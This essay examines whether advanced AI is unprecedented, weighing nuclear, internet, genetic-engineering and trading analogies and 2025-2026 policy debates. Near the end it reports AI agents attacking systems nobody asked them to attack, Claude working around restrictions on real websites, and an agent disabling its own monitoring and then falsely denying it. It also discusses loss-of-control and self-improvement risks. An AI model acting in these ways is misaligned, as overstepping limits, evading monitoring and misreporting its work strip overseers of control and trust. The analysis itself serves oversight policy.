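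Vietnam is strong evidence against relying on a favorite analogy, but it gives little support for refusing analogies altogether. Ball, who made the better forecast, also used an analogy, and Bundy went wrong partly by insisting that the American case was different. Officials have continued to reason by analogy. FPRI (2016), an American foreign policy institute, describes how comparisons with the First World War influenced the response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, how the Balkans then influenced policy on Libya in 2011, and how Libya influenced policy on Syria.

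### What separates good use from bad

Ball and his opponents both drew on a precedent, but Ball asked whether the things that had made intervention work in Korea were present in Vietnam, which is Hesse's test of a causal connection. Like South Korea, South Vietnam was an American ally with a communist neighbor to the north, but success depended much more on whether its government could hold the loyalty of its own people.

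A precedent also needs a known outcome. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Its officials relied only on Milford Haven, the British oil port they considered most comparable. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. With little effort, the officials could have listed several ports and seen how much their forecast depended on which one they chose.

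Even a careful procedure fails if the person running it chooses the cases badly. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". The label alone is a problem because few people would call a warning an alarm once it had come true, so a search for past alarms will mostly find false ones. A fairer class would include every serious scientific warning of a certain kind, chosen before anyone checked how the warnings turned out.

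### Acting early or acting late

A good forecast is of little use if it arrives after the rules have become hard to change. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that governments face a version of the Collingridge dilemma when they try to regulate a technology together. Early on, nobody knows enough about its risks and benefits, and the few countries that own most of it want to keep their advantage, so governments agree only on weak rules. Later they know more and the technology has spread, but by then companies, laws and habits have grown up around it. The weak early rules add to the problem, because negotiators build on them rather than starting again.

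Rabitz's main example of late action is nuclear safety. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to two treaties within a year, one on reporting accidents and one on helping afterward, and a general safety convention followed in 1994. Rabitz finds that these agreements mostly made existing voluntary standards binding without making them much stricter. His example of early action is synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, for which governments have so far produced little beyond guidelines and declarations.

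The theory fits Baruch's plan quite well, since one country had the bomb and the others did not know what they would be giving up. The theory is harder to test on nuclear safety. Rabitz says that governments would have agreed on stronger rules if the industry had been less entrenched, but governments also dislike foreign inspectors on principle, which could explain the weak treaties just as well. His argument is also about agreements between countries. A single legislature can pass strict rules early, as Europe did for crops, and still face entrenchment afterwards.

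Waiting favors those who gain from a technology over those it harms. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread across society. By the time the harms are clear, somebody is usually earning money from the technology and will defend it. This is a reason to act early, but only with rules that are easy to change.

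An expiry date may not be enough, as the nuclear liability limit shows. The NIH's approach worked better because the agency could amend its own rules and researchers pressed it to do so. It would probably work less well where an industry wanted to keep a privilege. Governments could also begin as Sweden did with its fund, by acting on a rough comparison they expect to be wrong and setting up a payment they can raise or lower as they learn more.

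### From projects and conflicts to technologies

These findings apply only partly to technologies. Green and Armstrong's experts chose from a short list of outcomes that became known fairly soon. A forecaster in 1975 had no such list for recombinant DNA, and no expert had direct experience of a similar technology from beginning to end. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could search thousands of IT projects for similar ones, but there are very few technologies like the atomic bomb, and people disagree about how to measure their effects.

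The findings should hold best for the parts of a forecast that concern how people and institutions behave. Forecasters can draw on many past cases to judge whether Congress will extend a temporary law, whether a company will police itself against its own interest, or whether rival powers will accept inspectors, and the answers depend rather little on how the technology works. These questions also resemble the disputes and budgets that the researchers studied. Technical questions, such as what a foreign gene does inside a bacterium, are different because specialists could narrow down the answer by comparison but still needed an experiment to settle it.

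## Who calls advanced AI unprecedented, and who disagrees

Most people who call advanced AI unprecedented also say what it resembles. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the stronger ones their developers expect to build. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of the company's leaders, says such systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created" and calls for an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Skeptics compare advanced AI to electricity or the internet. Nearly everyone in this argument makes a comparison, but they disagree about which one to use and what rules should follow from it.

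### Developers who borrow institutions

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said in the OpenAI statement that it was conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They said superintelligence would need "special treatment", but they proposed a familiar kind of institution to govern it. An international authority, "something like an IAEA", would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies released the results.

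OpenAI gave fewer reasons for choosing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model than Lilienthal's consultants had given for their own choice in 1946. The agency inspects plants that nations or companies own, an approach the consultants had rejected as too weak. OpenAI suggested that tracking computing power and electricity would help, but did not explain why inspectors would find AI easier to follow than uranium.

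OpenAI wanted no licenses or audits for weaker models. It described the risks of the systems then on sale as similar to those of "other Internet technologies", so it was claiming novelty only for products it had not yet built. That position is consistent if the future systems differ from the current ones as much as OpenAI believed, but its statement gave no figure for the threshold between them.

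In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected AI to bring challenges "that we have no prior experience in handling". He still thought the best analogy for the time being was with cars, airplanes or drugs, and he wanted rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. If the most powerful systems came to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", he would consider stricter measures. This conditional claim is easier to argue with than a flat statement that nothing compares, although there is no agreed way to tell when a model has moved from one category to the other.

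By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because researchers could not have used the time. He compared studying that year's weak models to learn about dangerous ones with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his advice because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

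In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the whole field. Amodei still opposed a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. The first three principles have close equivalents in aviation and banking, but the last two do not, because an airplane does not help design the next airplane. Amodei's claim that AI can help build its successors therefore supports only the last two principles, and he can defend the first three without it. The nearest precedent for the last two may be the delay that biologists accepted before the Asilomar conference, which also gave people time to work on safety.

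### "Normal technology" in 2025 and 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will have small effects. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stressed that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They mainly reject the claim about mechanism, which they describe as treating AI like a separate species.

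"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases its forecast on earlier general-purpose technologies. It separates the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each happens at its own speed and the slowest limits the overall pace, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, so governments should try to reduce uncertainty and make society better at absorbing harm.

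Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organization. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) kept the central forecast that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than the technology does. They still preferred resilience to relying on well-behaved models alone, but three things had changed.

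In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw no need to consider others. By 2026 their group took recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it the first item on their research agenda. Their early tests suggested that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They also moved from saying that people could keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions" to saying that adapting to it would require "dramatic institutional change". These statements are compatible, because the first is about restricting AI and the second is about reforming bodies such as those that oversee drug trials, but the emphasis is very different. In 2025 they argued against both utopians and prophets of doom. By 2026 they were also criticizing people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed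 and resist self-driving cars even where these are safer than human drivers.

They now agree with many developers that capabilities will keep improving quickly. The remaining disagreement is about hospitals, courts and companies. The record of earlier technologies is a much better guide to these institutions than to the inner workings of a model.

Some critics respond to the thesis by explaining why people believe it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people, including oliviahelens, would like it to be true. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi use a similar argument against the other side in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that the old dream still shapes policy. Neither argument does much to show which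 side is right. Szilard, for example, had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made real ones possible.

Others object to the word "normal" itself, including Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a university series on AI in education. People tend to hear "normal" as a reason to accept something, whatever Narayanan and Kapoor meant by it.

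### Critics who expect worse than any precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strictest claim about why advanced AI is unprecedented. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers have always learned from failures, but that nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence. If so, past technologies are a misleading guide, because somebody was always left to correct the mistake. Yet they explain the difficulty by comparing AI with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security.

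Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on whether dangerous failures will happen without smaller ones first. Amodei treats the attack by OpenAI's agents as a small failure that served as a warning, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. They can answer that a fix that works on a weak system may not work on one that understands the fix.

Other critics think Amodei's remedy is far too small for the danger he describes. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and wants the car to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he objects that Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *On Dario’s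 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls even the best safety practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

Developers reply that nobody could enforce a stop. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that stopping would require something like a global surveillance regime, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. This objection is serious, but it partly applies to their own plans too, because a worldwide limit on the pace of AI needs nearly as much verification as a worldwide halt.

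### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that people have likened AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, selected from searches of academic databases and the web, that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, military strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

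Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology usually object that the two are too different. Hatz answers that researchers use the comparison in three ways that do not require close similarity.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back because its rivals could sabotage its data centers.

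Several of the works also cite the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still be informative because of the differences between the two technologies. For example, inspectors can detect radioactive material but not a copied file, so some researchers concluded that governments should control computer chips instead of software.

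The third use is to make radical ideas respectable. If officials once seriously considered an international monopoly over atomic energy, a researcher who proposes one over computing power sounds less eccentric.

Hatz makes a good case for the first two. The third is weaker because it relies on people having seriously considered the atomic proposal, which failed. Their discussion of it does not show how likely it was to succeed. Her selection of works also favors her conclusion. She included only works that examine a nuclear case closely and use it to make recommendations, so people who think the comparison is worthless would mostly be missing. Her review shows how researchers use the analogy, but it does not test whether their recommendations are good.

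Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American defense researchers, reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of fission is a weapon.
- Nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, but AI has no ingredient that a few countries can withhold so completely. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and anyone can copy a finished model.
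- A country either has the bomb or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees.

The second reason is the most important because it concerns the causal connection on which nuclear controls depend. Researchers in Hatz's review have a partial reply. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could make verification manageable by concentrating on this hardware. Uranium was also less scarce than Groves believed in 1945. The spread of bombs is limited because the plants that process uranium are hard to build and hide, and chip factories are hard to build too. But the reply works better for training a model than for using one, because once somebody releases a model for download, controls on chips do little to restrict its use.

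On the third reason, Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven, so their argument does not rule out the case that worries OpenAI most. They also make a novelty claim by describing nuclear weapons as unique in human history. They recommend the Food and Drug Administration and the international bodies for aviation and telecommunications as models instead of nuclear governance, a position close to Amodei's.

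Rebecca Gibbons, a specialist in nuclear policy, objects to how officials compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from AI, and a wartime race is a poor way to get that time. Supporters can reply that the comparison only describes the scale of effort they want. But the original project was a race against a German bomb program that never came close to succeeding, which is a reason to check a rival's progress before racing.

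Gibbons finds the analogy useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies can decide almost alone to release a model that others may misuse on a large scale. She notes that the comparison is limited because the harm from a model comes later and through other people. Company heads are also easier to overrule than presidents, as Anthropic's experience in June 2026 showed.

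Vermeer avoids choosing one precedent for all AI. He matches four histories to different kinds:

| Kind of AI | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Low risk | The internet |
| Dangerous but easy to obtain | Genetic engineering |
| The same, but with a warning against this model | Encryption |

This sorting is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is like a bomb, for the reason McCray gave about nanotechnology. But one model can change rows. It may cost billions of dollars to train and then become easy to obtain if its files leak. People would also have to agree on how dangerous AI is before using the table, and they don't. Vermeer's defenders can answer that the sorting at least shows what people disagree about.

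*Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by Röhrlich, a historian of the atomic agency, warns against expecting nuclear history to provide a blueprint for governing AI. She points out that most nuclear crises were arguments about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was, although people often say that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI lacks one. Governments negotiated the line and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most reliable ones.

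### What governments and companies borrowed

Officials have mostly relied on existing forms of regulation. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gave these models their own procedure, which implies a modest claim about how they should be governed, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The procedure resembles the review of a drug before sale, except that the government cannot refuse approval. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release details of the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how well the comparison fits.

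The government found that power in existing export controls. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the combined result as licensing in practice. Officials didn't need a new law or a claim that AI was unprecedented. One disadvantage of using the old law is that Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. Export controls also worked poorly for encryption, the case Vermeer warns about. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but the software spread anyway, and the government gave up most of the restrictions around 2000.

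President Trump made the year's plainest claim of novelty, and it led to the mildest rules. In September he told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026). A week later he signed an order for federal agencies to use that name (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The same day, he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, all ordinary tools of corporate governance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". As with nanotechnology in 2000, a claim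 about how big the technology would be led to no new regulator.

Amodei took the idea of evaluators inside companies from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR had employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. The comparison describes their access well but exaggerates their authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. Anthropic chose its evaluators and can require narrow redactions, though it cannot veto what they publish. A law like the one Amodei proposes could reduce some of that difference in authority.

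In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz cited the early internet as a precedent for AI, urging Congress to adopt few rules and prevent a patchwork of state laws, as it and President Clinton had done then. The House voted that month to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the administration still prefers a "light-touch" approach and could veto stricter legislation.

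The comparison leaves out the states' role in regulating the internet. Congress barred some state taxes and protected online services through Section 230, but states could still pass many internet laws of their own. California's 2002 law requiring companies to tell people about stolen data became a model for every other state. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) instead argue for national rules on the grounds that AI is central to national security and foreign relations, which are federal responsibilities. That argument doesn't depend on why the internet grew. It is stronger for dangerous models than for problems such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

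### Who gains from each comparison

Anthropic gains most visibly from calling AI dangerous. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was telling investors that it could sell into a $30 trillion market. A leader benefits if everyone slows down together, and large firms can afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei published his November proposals, though one morning's trading is poor evidence. Lawfare quotes the company calling its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". That bet also gives the company a reason to believe that careful companies can make the risk small.

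Some of Anthropic's positions go against its commercial interests. Parekh reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass laws stricter than federal rules, and wants companies that comply with those rules to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only protection would ask for the opposite, as reactor builders did in 1957 when they sought limits on their liability.

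Companies that want fewer rules benefit when AI is compared to the internet or called "normal", whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor intend this. The three skeptics also have a stake in their thesis. Their newsletter is named after it, a book is due in 2027, and their new organization will need funding. Critics who predict catastrophe sell books and newsletters too, and their institutes depend on donors who share their fear. The Energy Department runs laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, and a second such project would bring those laboratories money. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January. They have just won an election in which voters were unhappy about AI.

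Since everyone has an interest, one useful test is whether they accept the unwelcome parts of their own comparison. Amodei accepts the groundings and lawsuits that come with aviation rules. The commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project proposed long contracts for private companies, although the government owned the original project's factories. Supporters of the internet model seldom mention what happened to privacy. Electricity, the favorite example of a normal technology, became safe enough for houses only after decades of fires, wiring codes and inspections, and Kapoor and his colleagues now say that institutions will need serious reform.

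## Testing the claim about AI one property at a time

People who call AI unprecedented are usually making more than one claim, and the evidence may support only some of them. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) wrote that "the pace of iteration in the ecosystem is unprecedented" and that safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours rather than years.

The remark about pace is a claim about size, and its truth depends on what counts as an iteration. If an iteration is a new release, the claim is false, because by 2011 Amazon's engineers were already putting new code on its website every 11.6 seconds on average. If an iteration is a gain in what the best models can do, the claim might be true, and researchers have ways to check.

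The remark about incidents is a claim about mechanism, and the mechanism it describes is real but not new. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, disrupting cash machines and airline flights. To show that AI does harm in a new way, Makrehchi would need to identify something that Slammer could not do, such as trying a different attack after the first one failed.

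Makrehchi also claims that treaties may be too slow and that oversight has to work at "software speed", and proposes a fair test of this. Existing methods are adequate if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and inadequate if harm grows faster than oversight. The response to computer worms gives some reason for optimism. Within weeks of the first big worm, in November 1988, the US government had funded an emergency response center without needing a treaty.

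### Speed of improvement and adoption

Models reach the top score on most AI tests within months or years, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

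Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The units are hard to interpret by themselves, so Ho and colleagues converted them into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies that length by 7.6.

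They also estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that each year developers need about one-sixth as much computing power to reach the same capability. In 2024, Anson Ho and others had estimated a roughly threefold yearly improvement.

Computer chips, the usual comparison, improved much more slowly, with transistor counts doubling about every two years. DNA sequencing is a closer match. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, or about 5.5-fold a year, before the decline slowed. So a technology has improved this fast before, although cheaper sequencing only produced more of one kind of data, while more efficient training also helps developers build models with new abilities.

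Rapid gains in efficiency are a problem for any rule with a fixed threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match such a model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An agency that can amend its own rules every few months, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA, could keep up much better than a legislature. Even yearly reviews may be too slow, as the scientists who lead the International AI Safety Report said of their own work in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report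 can track*.

Adoption has also been fast. The table shows how long each technology took to reach half of American homes or, for AI, half of adults under 65. The AI figure comes from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

| Technology | Start | Reached half | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light | First New York power station, 1882 | About 1925 | 43 |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 2000 | 19 |
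| Internet | Open to commerce, 1995 | 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | By August 2025 | Under 3 |

The comparison favors AI because electricity companies had to dig up streets and wire houses, while anyone with a phone could open a chatbot for free. The table also counts people who tried a chatbot only once that month. Bick and his colleagues found that workers were using generative AI for only 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. Factories also adopted electricity slowly, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit from it. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power in 1899 and about half by 1920.

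Revenue is a rough guide to how much people value what they use. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. *The Wall Street Journal* has since reported that OpenAI's revenue barely changed in the two months to the end of November.

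The internet is therefore a usable precedent for adoption. It suggests that governments will have only a few years before a product is in most homes, and that they should not expect companies to protect customers' data voluntarily in the meantime.

### Generality across tasks

Electricity can power almost anything, but somebody has to build a different machine for each job. The computer is the closest precedent for a general-purpose AI model because the same machine can do a new job when given a different program. AI goes a step further in the same direction, since the model needs only a different request.

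*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while two other recent models scored about 21%. Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects, but the best reported score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

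AI progress varies more between tasks than a single number can show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how METR, the nonprofit evaluator, tested models on longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success over many attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration on several measures, seemingly from the release of "reasoning" models in 2024, but cautioned that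 it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Companies also emphasize different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a programming test, and lower on a test that used images, than their overall capability predicted. They found the opposite pattern in some Gemini models.

An inspector can test a payroll program on payrolls, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general AI model to do, so the comparison with computers doesn't hold for testing. Medicine has a partial answer. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, doctors may prescribe it for others, and a patient can sue a careless doctor. Regulators of medicine, lending and hiring could likewise keep responsibility for AI in their own fields and demand evidence from those fields, because a high score in programming is weak evidence of good judgment. A few dangers, such as help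 with weapons, belong to no single field, so somebody has to test the model itself for them.

### Acting without step-by-step instruction

Delegating work is an old practice, and courts have long dealt with agents who disobey instructions. In 1862 an English court heard a case about a London bus driver who had swerved to block a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had given him written instructions not to obstruct other buses. The court still held the company liable because he had been doing its business, even though he did it badly.

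Automated trading is the closest precedent among machines. On August 1, 2012, the American firm Knight Capital began trading with new software. Its staff had failed to install the software on one of eight servers, where an old function started up and sent millions of unwanted orders. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The rules that address such failures don't depend on understanding why a program misbehaved. Regulators already required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached the market, and they fined Knight for inadequate controls. Exchanges also halt trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast.

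AI companies have begun to publish reports of similar failures. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described how Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Both companies reported that the harm was mostly small.

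These reports show that such failures happen, but not how often. Nineteen cases could be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether they came from a thousand long assignments or a billion. Airlines and regulators can calculate accidents per million flights because they record the flights as well as the accidents. The companies also decide what to look for and what to publish, and some cases came to light months after they occurred.

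Three things limited the damage from trading programs but are missing from these cases. A trading program can only place and cancel orders, while an agent with internet access may find a method its developer never considered. An exchange records every order and can cancel bad trades, as American exchanges did with more than 20,000 trades after a sudden crash in May 2010, but nobody can take back private data once an agent has exposed it. Knight's software did not misreport what it had done, whereas OpenAI has described an agent that weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The comparison with employees fails for other reasons. A bus driver fears losing his job, and dismissing him removes the risk he poses, while thousands of identical copies of an agent may stay in use after one is shut down.

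The old rule on liability applies well to AI agents, since it puts the cost on the company that deployed the agent even if the agent ignored its instructions. There are also good precedents for limiting what an agent can reach and for having a stop control that the agent can't reach. But relying on limits alone is risky if an agent gets around restrictions, so developers would need independent records of what agents do, and the public would need to know how many assignments agents were given for each published failure.

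### AI helping to build its successors

Engineers have used computers to design better computers since the 1960s, and no one could lay out a modern chip by hand. Better tools helped, but they did not cause runaway progress, because the problems got harder at least as fast. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

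The most detailed evidence on whether AI differs from earlier technologies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures. On Anthropic's capability scale, which is similar to the one Ho and colleagues built, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

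Both numbers warrant caution. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. The scale also depends on modeling choices, so a one-unit gain in 2026 may not represent the same amount of progress as a one-unit gain in 2024. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could disclose the redaction, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%.

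The result depends heavily on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

Google's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release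 (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

Both statements can be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and AI could have helped engineers finish them sooner without increasing how much the best model improves each year. Three of the four came out after Argon, so something may have changed. But Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment, and Kavukcuoglu was talking to a newspaper about successful products. The October finding is better evidence for its date because it uses a defined measure, and Google has not published a comparable one for November.

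### From faster code to faster research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Capability comes from training compute multiplied by better methods, so if only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, progress on methods rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

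That agreement is weaker support than it appears. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people have not necessarily become better at judging their effect. The calculation also depends on the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally. If labor counted for only a third, it would have to become 8 to 27 times as productive, which would be a reason to suspect that something other than AI explains part of the acceleration.

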